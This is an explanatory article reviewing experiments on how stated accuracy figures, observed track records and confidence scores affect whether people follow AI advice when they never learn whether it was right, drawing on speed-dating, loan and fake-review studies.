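# Can stated accuracy and track records replace feedback on whether an AI was right?

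## What can tell people how good an AI is when they never learn whether it was right?

A loan officer reads an application and an AI model's prediction of whether the applicant will repay, then approves or refuses the loan. When the officer approves, the bank eventually learns whether the prediction was right, because the borrower repays or defaults. When the officer refuses, the bank never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The officer can work for years with only a partial idea of how good the model is.

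Outcomes can be missing for most cases. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), a statistics paper on credit scoring, analyses a German bank's records of 9,780 applications for consumer credit. The bank decided on them using a scorecard, a statistical model with 13 characteristics of the applicant. It accepted 4,000 applicants, of whom 169 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the other 5,780 would have repaid. The bank accepted only 6.5% of the applicants who were new customers, so the other 93.5% left no repayment record.

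The feedback is also one-sided. An officer who follows the model's advice will discover its mistaken approvals, since those borrowers default, but never its mistaken refusals. To learn whether a refusal was mistaken, the officer would have to override it and lend the money.

Many people, including loan officers, take advice from an AI without finding out whether it was correct. Designers who cannot give them that feedback tend to offer a substitute: the AI's accuracy on earlier cases, a display of its past results, a confidence score, or an occasional summary. Researchers in human–computer interaction have run experiments on how these substitutes affect people's decisions. A substitute may change how often people follow the AI, and it may change whether they follow it in the right cases. A study that measures only how often people follow the AI cannot show whether they make better decisions.

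### Experienced feedback and why it is often missing

Experienced feedback means learning after each decision whether the AI's answer was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Participants gave an updated answer after each conversation. One version of the experiment then showed them the correct answer, and another did not. By the fifth conversation, participants with feedback had learned whether the chatbot was right on four questions, while those without it could judge the chatbot only by its arguments.

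Outside a laboratory, there is often no correct answer to show users, or none yet. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, give college admissions, long-term investment and matchmaking as cases where a long time may pass before anyone can judge a model's advice. By then the user may have made hundreds of further decisions with it. They add that users can also lack feedback because designers sometimes fail to pass on what they know about a model's performance.

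A lender who rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid the loan. Statisticians call this problem "selective labels", because the true outcomes, or labels, exist only for the cases that somebody selected. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists school and job admissions, healthcare and criminal justice as further examples. In the standard example, bail, a judge who releases a defendant before trial can learn whether that person returns to court or commits another crime. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody can observe what would have happened, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statisticians can infer it only by adding assumptions.

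Some missing outcomes can be recovered. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) describes a hospital that wants to check a model's predictions of adverse events within 30 days but loses sight of patients who go elsewhere for later care. Linking different providers' records can fill in those cases, at a cost. Other questions can never be settled. Jones and colleagues mention that people now consult chatbots about relationship conflicts, among other things. Someone who follows such advice and resolves a quarrel still does not know whether different advice would have worked better.

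### Four stand-ins

Designers and researchers have mostly tried four kinds of substitute.

| Stand-in | What it reports | Over which cases | When the user sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated accuracy | The share of correct answers the AI achieved in earlier testing | Held-out data: test cases that the developers kept out of the model's training | Before the first task, sometimes again beside each answer |
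| Track record | The AI's past results, as a running total or broken down by type of task | Past cases whose outcomes somebody knows | During the work, usually near the advice |
| Confidence score | The AI's own estimate that one particular answer is correct | The case at hand | With the answer, before the user's final decision |
| Feedback round | Results for a whole block of tasks | The tasks the user has just completed | In a pause after the block |

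Of the four, only the confidence score can be different for every answer. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every loan application, so the loan officer can use it to decide how much to rely on the model in general, but not which predictions to doubt more than others. A track record broken down by type of task can separate self-employed applicants from salaried ones, for example, but not one self-employed applicant from another.

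The stand-ins also differ in when they require someone to know the right answers. A feedback round can take place only once someone knows them, so it can help when answers arrive late or are expensive to obtain, but not when they never arrive. A track record has the same requirement. A confidence score can be shown without known outcomes, but outcomes are needed to check whether the scores are accurate, meaning that answers with a score of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

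Stated accuracy does not fully avoid the problem of missing feedback, even though testing is finished before the user starts. Developers compute the figure by setting aside part of their data, training the model on the rest and counting its correct answers on the part they set aside, so that the model gets no credit for cases it has effectively memorised. A bank, for example, has repayment outcomes only for people it lent to, so the data it sets aside also cover only accepted applicants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* points out that an evaluation on such data measures the model's error for that group alone.

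Mansouri constructs an extreme case, restated here in terms of accuracy. Suppose a lender knows the outcome for a quarter of its applicants, and half of those repaid. One model predicts that everyone will repay, and another predicts that everyone will default. On the known cases, both are right 50% of the time. If all the remaining applicants would have repaid, the first model is 87.5% accurate overall and the second 12.5%; if they would all have defaulted, the figures are reversed. More data of the same kind would not help the lender choose. Real models and applicants are less extreme, but the missing outcomes that deprive a loan officer of feedback can also distort the accuracy figure the officer gets instead.

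### How the experiments work

Most studies of these stand-ins use some version of one procedure, which psychologists developed for advice between people under the name judge–advisor system. The user is the judge and the AI is the advisor. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, applied it to speed dating, and Lu and Yin took over the task. On each task:

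1. The user reads about a participant in a speed-dating event and the person he or she met, and predicts whether the participant wants to see that person again.
2. The user sees the AI's prediction, also a plain yes or no.
3. The user either keeps the first answer or changes it, and submits a final one.

The events were real and the participants recorded their wishes, so the researchers know the right answer to every task, but the user does not learn it.

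The tasks come in two phases. Researchers randomly assign users to groups, then either give each group different information about the AI, in the instructions or on a screen between the phases, or vary the AI's behaviour in the first phase. They then measure reliance in the second phase, where every group gets the same tasks and the same answers from the AI. If one group follows the AI more often there, the cause must be what that group learned earlier. Lu and Yin used 20 tasks in the first phase and 10 in the second. To measure the effect of a stated accuracy figure on its own, researchers can also measure reliance in the first phase, before users have seen any results.

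*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, users had to answer before seeing the advice. Researchers need that first answer to tell a user who changed her mind from one who agreed with the AI all along. In everyday use, though, people often look at the AI's answer before forming their own.

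The participants are another reason for some caution. In 20 of the 22 experiments, they were laypeople or crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. An experienced loan officer who answers to a manager may well treat an accuracy figure differently from someone paid $1.50 to guess about strangers' dates. Seven of the experiments also used a simulated AI whose answers the researchers had scripted. Not all the experiments withheld feedback completely. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of advice from several AIs at once, participants got immediate feedback on three training tasks before the 50 that counted.

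### Counting reliance

Reliance means following the AI's answer when making a decision. Many studies also ask users to rate how much they trust the AI, which is a different measure. One user may give an AI a high rating simply because it tends to agree with her, and another may follow an AI she distrusts because she has nothing better. Studies mostly measure reliance with two counts of behaviour.

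The agreement fraction is the share of all tasks on which the user's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements between the user and the AI in which the user changed to the AI's answer.

In an invented example, Ana judges ten loan applications as "will repay" or "will default". On six of them, her first answer matches the AI's, and she keeps it. On the other four they disagree, and she switches to the AI's answer twice and keeps her own twice. Her final answer matches the AI's on 6 + 2 = 8 of the 10 applications, an agreement fraction of 80%. She switched in 2 of the 4 disagreements, a switch fraction of 50%.

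The 80% overstates how much Ana relied on the AI, because most of it comes from cases where her first answer already matched the AI's. Her agreement fraction would have been 60% if she had ignored the AI and 100% if she had always switched to its answer. It can therefore vary by only 40 points, while her switch fraction can vary by 100, so a change in behaviour that moves the switch fraction by 25 points moves the agreement fraction by only 10. The denominator also matters when comparing studies. *More Isn't Always Better* describes the switch fraction as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their first answer to match the AI's, without restricting the count to disagreements. Taken literally, that would give Ana 2 out of 10, or 20%.

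Neither the agreement fraction nor the switch fraction depends on whether the AI was right. Suppose Ana and the AI were correct on five of the six tasks where they gave the same answer, and each was correct on two of the four where they disagreed. Each would have scored 7 out of 10 alone. Ana finishes with 9 correct if she switched to the AI's answer on the two tasks where it was right, but with 5 if she switched on the two where it was wrong. Her agreement fraction is 80% and her switch fraction is 50% in both cases.

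Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong, so measuring it requires the correct answers. Raees and Papangelis found that about half of the studies they reviewed use a pair of measures that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is the percentage of tasks on which the user switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the user began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the percentage on which the user kept their own answer, out of those where the user began right and the AI was wrong. Ana scores 100% on both measures if she finishes with 9 correct answers, and zero on both if she finishes with 5.

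### "Observed accuracy" is often a report too

Psychologists distinguish between learning about something from a description and learning about it from experience, and people can behave differently in the two cases. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018) applied this distinction to automated warnings about phishing emails in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*. A user can read a statement of how reliable the warnings are or find out by using the system over time. *Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* describes an experiment that separately varied whether users were told the system's reliability and whether they got feedback on their own choices.

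In many studies of AI advice, observed accuracy is a description given to users, as stated accuracy is, rather than something they learn from experience. Users in the experiments of Yin and colleagues got no feedback on any single prediction. After the first 20 tasks, one screen showed them their own accuracy so far and the model's. Yin and colleagues call the model's percentage on that screen observed accuracy. In the experiment where Lu and Yin revealed the model's performance, users likewise saw its overall accuracy on a screen between the phases.

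A percentage of this kind is closer to the user's own experience than a figure from held-out data, because it covers cases she has worked through herself. But she still reads it as a summary instead of experiencing feedback on each answer. A user who learns that the AI was right on 80% of 20 tasks knows that it made four mistakes but not which four. If she had received feedback on each answer, she might have noticed that all four mistakes concerned older couples, or that they were the answers she had doubted at the time.

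She can learn a little more if the screen also shows her own score. Suppose her first answers were right on 12 of the 20 tasks, the AI's were right on 16, and she remembers disagreeing with it 8 times. If the questions are yes-or-no, one of them must be right each time they disagree, so the AI's four extra correct answers mean that it was right in six of the disagreements and she was right in two. This is useful to know, but few people will work it out, and she still can't tell which two times she should have trusted herself.

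## Does telling people an AI's accuracy change how often they follow it?

Stated accuracy is the easiest of the four stand-ins to provide, since a designer only has to add a sentence to the instructions. Yin and colleagues measured the effect of that sentence alone in the first phase of their first experiment, before any of their 1,994 participants had seen results. The participants were workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that offers short paid tasks.

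### Same predictions, different labels

Each worker judged 20 speed-dating pairs with the model's help. Some workers read nothing about its accuracy. Others read that its predictions had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in a large earlier data set, and they saw the figure again with every prediction. All the figures were true even though everyone got the same predictions, because Yin and colleagues had built four models that achieved these scores on 500 held-out speed daters but gave identical answers for the pairs in the experiment.

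People followed the model more when they saw the higher accuracy figures. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023), which reports a later, similar experiment, summarizes the results. Workers who saw no figure ended up agreeing with the model on about 75% of tasks and switched to its answer in about 30% of disagreements. Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% did not change these rates, but 90% and 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

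The five-point rise in agreement reflects a larger rise in switching to the model's answer, because most of the agreement would have happened anyway. The numbers for workers who saw no accuracy figure imply that their first answers matched the model's on about 64% of tasks and differed on 36%. To reach 80% agreement, workers who saw the high figures must have switched in roughly 16 of every 36 disagreements, or 44%. By this estimate, seeing a high figure raised switching from 30% to 44%.

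Yin and colleagues report the size of the effect as eta squared, which is the share of all the variation in people's behaviour that goes with the group they belong to:

eta squared = variation between the groups' averages ÷ total variation between individuals

This measure is 0 if every group has the same average, and 1 if the groups differ but everyone within a group behaves identically. It was 0.061 for the switch fraction, so the label accounted for about 6% of the variation. Other differences between people, along with chance, accounted for nearly all the rest.

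An eta squared of that size can still accompany a noticeable change in the average. Suppose half of all users switch in 30% of disagreements on average and the other half in 45%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points within each half. Each half's average is 7.5 points from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.075², or about 0.0056. The variance within them is 0.3², or 0.09. Eta squared is therefore 0.0056 ÷ 0.0956, or about 0.06. A designer with thousands of users would see the second half follow the AI 1.5 times as often as the first, but could predict very little about any one user from the label.

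The effect on the agreement fraction was smaller, at 0.036, and the effect on reported trust was 0.049. Workers rated their trust in a survey at the end, after they had seen how the model performed, so the ratings measure how much they remembered trusting it earlier. About half the workers could earn 10 cents for each correct final answer on top of a flat $1.50. This bonus had no detectable effect on reliance or reported trust.

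### A step between 70% and 90%

Reliance did not rise steadily with the stated accuracy. Workers who saw 60% or 70% behaved much like those who saw no figure, and workers who saw 90% behaved much like those who saw 95%. Yin and colleagues compared all 45 pairs of their ten groups (four accuracy figures or none, each with and without the bonus) on two measures of reliance, which made 90 comparisons. In 48 of these, one group had seen 90% or 95% and the other had seen a lower figure or none, and 37 of those 48 differences were statistically significant. Only 2 of the other 42 differences were significant.

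People may assume an unlabelled model is right 60 to 70% of the time, or they may have no particular number in mind and see no reason to change what they were doing when shown a middling figure. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also cannot show more precisely where the step occurs, because nobody saw a figure between 70% and 90%.

A step is not unreasonable in itself. If a user answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability *a*, the AI with probability *p*, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the AI is the one who is right in a disagreement is

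*p*(1 − *a*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *p*)]

When a user who is right 65% of the time disagrees with the AI, the chance that the AI is right is 45% if its accuracy is 60%, 56% if it is 70%, 83% if it is 90% and 91% if it is 95%. A user with no other information should therefore keep her own answer whenever she disagrees with the 60% model and switch whenever she disagrees with any of the others. Real users do have other information, such as how sure they feel about a particular couple. Even so, switching in about 44% of disagreements is a weak response to a stated accuracy of 90% or 95%, unless people think they are very good at the task.

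### Is any figure better than none?

Lai and Tan (2019) found a different pattern in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*. Their participants, also from Mechanical Turk, each read 20 hotel reviews and judged whether they were genuine or fake. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid workers wrote the fake ones. People are very bad at this task, and without help they were right 51.1% of the time. The model was right on 87% of held-out reviews.

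One group of 80 people saw only the model's predictions. Other groups of 80 saw the same predictions with an accuracy figure, either the true 87% or a false, lower one. Two groups also read the figure explained as a frequency, for example that 50% accuracy meant the model was correct 5 out of 10 times.

| Accuracy figure shown with each prediction | Share of predictions people followed |
|---|---|
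| None | 64.4% |
| 50%, explained as "5 out of 10" | 66.8% |
| 50% | 74.5% |
| 60%, explained as a frequency | 74.3% |
| 60% | 76.9% |
| 70% | 78.6% |
| 87% (true) | 79.6% |

Telling people only that the model was 50% accurate raised how often they followed it by 10 percentage points, even though 50% accuracy on a two-way choice is no better than chance. Stating its true accuracy of 87% instead added only 5 more points. These figures also understate the change, because they count all cases where people agreed with the model, including those where they would have agreed anyway. If people's own guesses would have matched the model's half the time, they switched to its answer in about 29% of the remaining cases when told no accuracy, 49% when told 50%, and 59% when told 87%.

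It is odd that a stated accuracy of 50% persuades anyone, since it gives them no reason to believe the model. Lai and Tan point to earlier research showing that many people, including doctors, struggle to interpret numbers and act on them. Another of their results suggests that almost any added detail will persuade people, even an uninformative one. When they highlighted randomly chosen words in the reviews and gave no accuracy figure, people followed 73.4% of predictions, almost as many as with the 50% figure.

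The frequency explanation removed most of this effect when the stated accuracy was 50%. People who read that the model was correct 5 out of 10 times followed it about as often as people who had seen no figure. At 60%, the explanation made much less difference.

Other experiments did not find that stating an AI's accuracy makes people rely on it more. In Kim and Song's (2020) *The effect of message framing and timing on the acceptance of artificial intelligence's suggestion*, people accepted an AI's suggestion more readily when they had read nothing about its performance, the opposite of what Lai and Tan found. In an experiment by He and colleagues, participants decided on ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's recommendation. The 92 people who read that the AI was 75% accurate followed it about as often as the 87 who read nothing, and they did not report trusting it more.

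The result of He and colleagues is consistent with the speed-dating experiment, where a stated accuracy of 70% also had no detectable effect. But He and colleagues could have missed a small effect, because they recruited enough people to detect only what they call a moderate one (an eta squared of about 0.06). Yin and colleagues found an effect of roughly that size with labels that went up to 95%, and a label of 75% would presumably have a smaller effect.

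Kim and Song's result is harder to reconcile with Lai and Tan's. The results may differ because a stated accuracy raises or lowers people's opinion of the AI depending on what they expected. A figure of 80% would disappoint someone who assumes that computers hardly ever make mistakes, but it might impress someone who doubts that a machine can recognise a fake review. To test this, researchers would have to ask people how accurate they expect the AI to be before showing them the figure.

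### Trust can rise without more following

Researchers have long studied whether to tell operators of military and industrial equipment how often their automated systems make mistakes. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) review some of this work in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated*. They report that uninformed operators tended to form unrealistic expectations, while operators who knew a system's reliability came to trust and rely on it more appropriately.

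Their own experiment was about false alarms. Seventy people, recruited from a university community, searched sonar images for underwater mines while an automated system marked suspicious objects. The system had two settings, both of which were right on 83% of images. One raised a false alarm on 12% of the images without a mine, while the other did so on 24% but missed fewer real mines. Before each block of images, the researchers told some participants how often to expect false alarms. Nobody received feedback on their decisions during these blocks.

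The informed participants reported more trust in the system on both settings, with no detectable difference between the two, so learning about a high false-alarm rate did not put them off. Yet the system's extra alarms swayed them less. When the system raised more alarms, uninformed participants became readier to report a mine themselves, while the informed participants' readiness hardly changed.

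### Percent correct or percent wrong

A designer can describe the same AI as right 80% of the time or wrong 20% of the time. Psychologists call this choice framing. People generally judge things, including AI systems, more favourably when the description is positive.

Hunsicker, König and Langer, in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, asked 468 people to choose an AI system for a hospital, employer, lender or court. The most accurate of the three systems was also the hardest to understand. Half the participants read accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and the other half read the equivalent error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%. The first group rated their chosen system as more competent and more trustworthy, by just under 0.2 points on a five-point scale. The wording had no detectable effect on which system participants chose,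 and they never had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice.

There is less evidence on whether the wording affects how often people follow an AI. Hunsicker and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Septiari and Goedono in which people accepted a decision aid's recommendations more often when told it was correct in 8 out of 10 cases than when told it was incorrect in 2 out of 10. A newer experiment is less clear than its summary suggests. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from the proportions of dark and light cells in tissue samples. An AI suggested a diagnosis for each of 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all with the same mix of colours. Some students had read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing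 about its accuracy.

Vicente and Matute found no significant difference in following wrong suggestions between students told how often the AI was wrong and students told how often it was right. This comparison does not support their conclusion that emphasising errors, more than emphasising accuracy, made students less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The only significant difference between groups was between students who had read "20% wrong" and those who had read nothing, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Either wording may have made students more careful. The students could also check the suggestions against the samples, so they depended less on the figure than someone guessing about strangers' dates.

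### Explaining the figure with a comparison

If people respond weakly to accuracy figures because they don't understand them, a better explanation should help. He and colleagues tried analogies in their loan experiment. A third group (102 people) read that the AI was 75% accurate and that this was about as reliable as something from everyday life: a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca vaccine's protection against Covid, or the punctuality of French trains.

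The analogies did not change how often people followed the AI or how much they said they trusted it. People with weaker number skills, who might have needed the help most, did not respond differently from the rest. In a second experiment by He and colleagues, 248 people each saw several analogies, and their reliance again did not improve.

Some participants liked the comparisons. On a five-point scale of usefulness, the comparison with weather forecasts averaged 3.7 and the one with French trains 2.4, partly because many people had no idea how punctual French trains are. People who knew the subject of their analogy well also rated the AI as easier to understand. But these are self-reported impressions, and He and colleagues did not test whether anyone could work out what 75% accuracy implied. An analogy can also bring in unrelated opinions, as when one participant distrusted the AI because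 they distrusted weather forecasts.

He and colleagues suspect that people understand the figure well enough but overestimate their own ability to judge loan applications. This would explain why a clearer figure did not help, since someone who believes she is right 80% of the time has no reason to defer to an AI that is right 75% of the time. The researchers leave testing this idea to later research.

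Lai and Tan's frequency explanation did change behaviour, at least for the 50% figure. It gave people the number of correct answers to expect, whereas with an analogy they have to know how reliable something else is. The mistake to correct was also more obvious, since people had been treating answers no better than a coin toss as recommendations.

### What people think the percentage covers

To use an accuracy figure well, a person has to know which cases it describes. Yin and colleagues ask at the start of their paper how well laypeople understand that a model's accuracy on held-out data may differ from its accuracy in use, where the cases can be quite unlike the test cases. But their experiments measure how people act on the figure, and someone can follow a 95% model more often without having thought about where the 95% came from. A single figure for a chatbot would need even more explaining,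 because a score on mathematics problems is weak evidence of how often it is right about tax law.

Vicente and Matute's experiment suggests that people don't keep closely to a stated accuracy figure. After the task, students estimated what share of the AI's recommendations had been wrong. The true share was 16.7%. Students who had read nothing about accuracy guessed 22% on average, those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct", which implies the same 20%, guessed 35%. They had all worked through the AI's 60 suggestions by then, so these estimates mix what they had read with what they had noticed. Still, the students given a figure were further from the true share than those without one.

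Even researchers can be unclear about what a percentage covers. Knocton and colleagues read their informed participants a script that gave the higher false-alarm rate as 24% of trials. The system actually raised false alarms on 24% of the trials without a mine. Those made up half of all trials, so a participant who took the script literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

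An overall accuracy figure would not have helped those participants either. It was 83% on both settings, but they needed to know how far to trust an alarm and how far to trust the absence of one. On the setting with fewer false alarms, 39 of the system's 45 alarms (87%) marked real mines, and the system was right on 80% of the images it left unmarked. On the setting with more false alarms, those figures were 79% and 88%.

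## What happens when an AI's observed results differ from its stated accuracy?

A loan officer reads that a model is 90% accurate. She later learns that it was right on only 11 of her last 20 applications, or 55%. How she should treat its next prediction depends on which figure she uses.

Yin and colleagues made a model's observed accuracy differ from its stated accuracy. Halfway through 40 speed-dating tasks, a screen showed workers their own accuracy so far and the model's. The researchers controlled the model's figure by choosing which couples to include.

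### After an observed accuracy of 80%

In the first experiment, with 1,994 workers, the screen always showed that the model had scored 80%. This was higher than the stated accuracy for workers who had read 60% or 70%, and lower for those who had read 90% or 95%. The stated accuracy still affected behaviour, but its effect shrank on all three measures.

| Measure | Effect of stated accuracy before the screen (eta squared) | After the screen |
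|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

In the earlier example of two equal groups of users, an eta squared of about 0.06 corresponded to a gap of 15 percentage points in switching. An eta squared of 0.014 would correspond to a gap of about 7 points, so by this measure the effect on switching roughly halved.

Before the screen, workers with a 70% label behaved much like those with a 60% label or no label. Afterwards, their switching no longer differed detectably from that of workers with a 90% or 95% label. Only five pairs of groups still differed significantly in switching, and in four of those pairs, one group had a 60% label and the other had a 90% or 95% label.

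The effect shrank mainly because the other workers caught up with those who had high labels, not because people with high labels lost faith in the model. All ten groups agreed with the model more often after the screen than before, including those for whom 80% was below the stated accuracy. Switching also rose in all ten, but the rise was not statistically significant in three of the four groups with a 90% or 95% label.

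It is a little surprising that reliance rose at all, because Yin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people stopped trusting an algorithm once they saw it make a mistake, even though it outperformed human judges. The speed-dating workers saw only a percentage, which may reduce trust less than seeing a mistake does.

### After a very good or a very bad result

Yin and colleagues ran two more experiments to find out whether the result depended on the figure of 80%.

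| Experiment | Workers | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy | Did stated accuracy still affect switching after the screen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Yes, but less than before |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% | No detectable effect |
| 2 | | 60% or 90% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Yes, at all three levels |

In the second experiment, the model was right on either 11 or all 20 of the first 20 tasks. Before workers saw the model's score, those given a 90% label followed it more than those given a 60% label in both cases. This difference persisted after a perfect score. After a score of 55%, it disappeared or became too small to detect. A gap as large as the remaining one would arise by chance about half the time even if the label had no effect. Each of these groups had roughly 190 people, so the comparison could easily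 have missed a gap of five percentage points in switching.

This experiment cannot show how much the observed accuracy mattered, because workers who saw 55% and those who saw 100% had judged different couples throughout. The third experiment fixed this by varying the model's predictions between groups only in the first 20 tasks. In the last 20, all groups saw the same predictions, and the model was right 80% of the time. Workers who had seen a higher score on the screen switched to the model's answer more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%.

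The stated figure also mattered in this experiment, even for workers who saw a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues think the result differs from their second experiment because the stated figures were further apart, at 50% and 90% rather than 60% and 90%. The size of the gap may not be the only reason. A worker who reads that the model is 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss, and then sees a score of 55% has two reasons to think the model is useless. A worker who reads 60% expects a model slightly better than guessing, and a score of 55% roughly matches that.

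### Comparing the model with oneself

Why would people who expected 95% and got 80% follow a model more? Yin and colleagues considered three comparisons that a worker might make on seeing the screen:

- **Observed against stated.** She follows the model more if it did better than its stated accuracy, and less if it did worse.
- **Stated against her own score.** She follows it more if its stated accuracy is higher than her own score.
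- **Observed against her own score.** She follows it more if it scored higher than she did on the same tasks.

After the screen, workers who saw labels of 90% and 95% followed the model more. If they had compared its observed accuracy with its stated accuracy, they should have followed it less.

To separate the other two possibilities, Yin and colleagues looked at 176 workers who scored above the model's stated accuracy of 60% or 70% but below its observed 80%. If these workers had compared themselves with the stated figure, they would have concluded they were better than the model and followed it less. Instead, their switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group. The rise was statistically significant for the 146 workers with a 60% label, but the 30 with a 70% label were too few for a clear result. Of the three comparisons, only the one between the model's observed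 score and the worker's own is consistent with all of these results.

It also makes sense for users to compare the AI's accuracy with their own. The earlier formula for disagreements on yes-or-no questions puts the AI's chance of being right above 50% exactly when the AI is more accurate than the user. A user with nothing else to go on should therefore side with whoever has the better record, even if neither record is good. For example, a user who is right 55% of the time should defer to an AI that is right 60% of the time whenever they disagree. Accordingly, Yin and colleagues suggest that designers have people try a task on their own first, so that they know how good they are at it before deciding how much to rely on a model.

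This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers scored at least as well as the model, so the first experiment provides little evidence about whether people who beat a model later follow it less. Every worker saw the screen, so there was no comparison group to show whether reliance would have risen anyway after 20 tasks of practice. Yin and colleagues also describe this analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not committed to the hypothesis before collecting the data.

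The second experiment had one exception. Some workers had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw that it had scored 55%, and had scored even lower themselves. If they had only compared scores, they should have followed the model more. Their agreement with it rose by 1.7 percentage points, their switching fell by 1.2 points, and their reported trust fell by about a third of a point on a ten-point scale, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The 35-point gap between the model's stated and observed accuracy seems to have cancelled any benefit of its outscoring them. Gaps of 10 or 15 points in the first experiment had no similar effect.

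People can make the same comparison with a stated figure if they have some idea of their own ability. In one experiment in *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) asked 162 students which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting. The students could press a key to get an algorithm's answer after a one-second wait, and had read that it was right 70% of the time on both easy and hard images. In training, the students were right on about 94% of easy images, and those who also trained on hard images were right on only 53% of the hard ones. In the main task, students asked for the algorithm's answer on 8% of easy images and on 30 to 40% of hard ones. The 40% came from those who had practised on hard images and discovered how badly they did.

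These students could tell at a glance which images were hard, so they knew when a 70% accurate algorithm was worth consulting. A speed-dating worker can't judge this as easily because most couples look about equally predictable, and she has little reason to suspect that she is guessing until the screen appears.

Liang and colleagues also checked whether the algorithm's early mistakes discouraged students from asking for help. Students could see when the algorithm was wrong on easy images, and some saw several errors in their first 20 trials. These students later asked for help with hard images about as often as the others. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the stated accuracy of 70%, which they say had prepared students for errors. That explanation is plausible but untested, because every student was given the figure.

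### Measuring the two effects side by side

Yin and colleagues report no effect sizes for their third experiment, so it does not settle whether stated or observed accuracy matters more. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) measured the effects of both with the same speed-dating task. Their 1,224 workers read that a model was either 60% or 90% accurate. The model then got either 11 or 19 of the first 20 tasks right, and the screen reported its observed accuracy as 55% or 95%. For the last 20 tasks, every group saw the same predictions, of which 16 were right. Each prediction also carried a confidence score, which had little effect on how often people followed the prediction.

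Rechkemmer and Yin express their results as Cohen's *d*, which measures the gap between two groups against the ordinary differences between people:

*d* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation within the groups

If two groups differ by 15 percentage points on average, and individuals typically lie 30 points from their own group's average, *d* is 0.5. Unlike a gap in percentage points, *d* can be compared across measures with different scales, such as a switch fraction and a trust rating from 1 to 10.

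| Measure, in the last 20 tasks | Effect of stated accuracy (90% against 60%) | Effect of observed accuracy (95% against 55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch fraction | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Reported trust | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Belief that each prediction was correct | 0.27 | 0.45 |

Observed accuracy had a larger effect than stated accuracy on every measure. The estimated effect of stated accuracy on reported trust was 0.10, but the uncertainty range includes zero, so stated accuracy may have had no effect on trust by then.

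Another of Rechkemmer and Yin's results can be used to convert these effect sizes into switching rates. In the first half of the experiment, a gap of 5.5 percentage points in switching corresponded to a *d* of 0.17, which implies a standard deviation of about 32 points. If people varied as much in the second half, a *d* of 0.75 means that workers who had seen 95% accuracy switched in about 24 more of every 100 disagreements than those who had seen 55%. The *d* of 0.19 for the two stated figures means a difference of about 6. Assuming that switching follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen worker from the group that saw 95% would switch more often than one from the group that saw 55% about 70% of the time. For the two stated figures, the equivalent is about 55%, where 50% would mean no effect.

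In a supplement, Rechkemmer and Yin also report eta squared for switching, which was 0.126 for observed accuracy and 0.009 for stated accuracy. The effect of observed accuracy is therefore fourteen times as large by eta squared, but four times as large by *d*. These ratios are consistent because eta squared grows with the square of the gap between groups. The fourfold figure better reflects how differently people behaved.

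Stated accuracy had a much larger effect on workers who had seen the AI perform well. Rechkemmer and Yin estimated that its effect on switching was 0.41 greater among workers who had seen 95% accuracy than among those who had seen 55%. Since the two effects average about 0.19, the effect must have been roughly 0.4 after a good result and close to zero after a bad one. Reported trust followed the same pattern. The near-zero effect after a bad result matches the second experiment of Yin and colleagues. Rechkemmer and Yin had about 300 workers per label instead of 190, so it is less likely that both studies missed a sizeable effect.

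A high stated accuracy helped a model mainly when its results were also good, and barely helped one that had just scored 55%.

### Does observing count for more than being told?

The stated and observed figures differed in several ways besides whether people read them or saw them, and any of these could have favoured the observed one. So we can't conclude from these numbers that people believe what they see over what they read.

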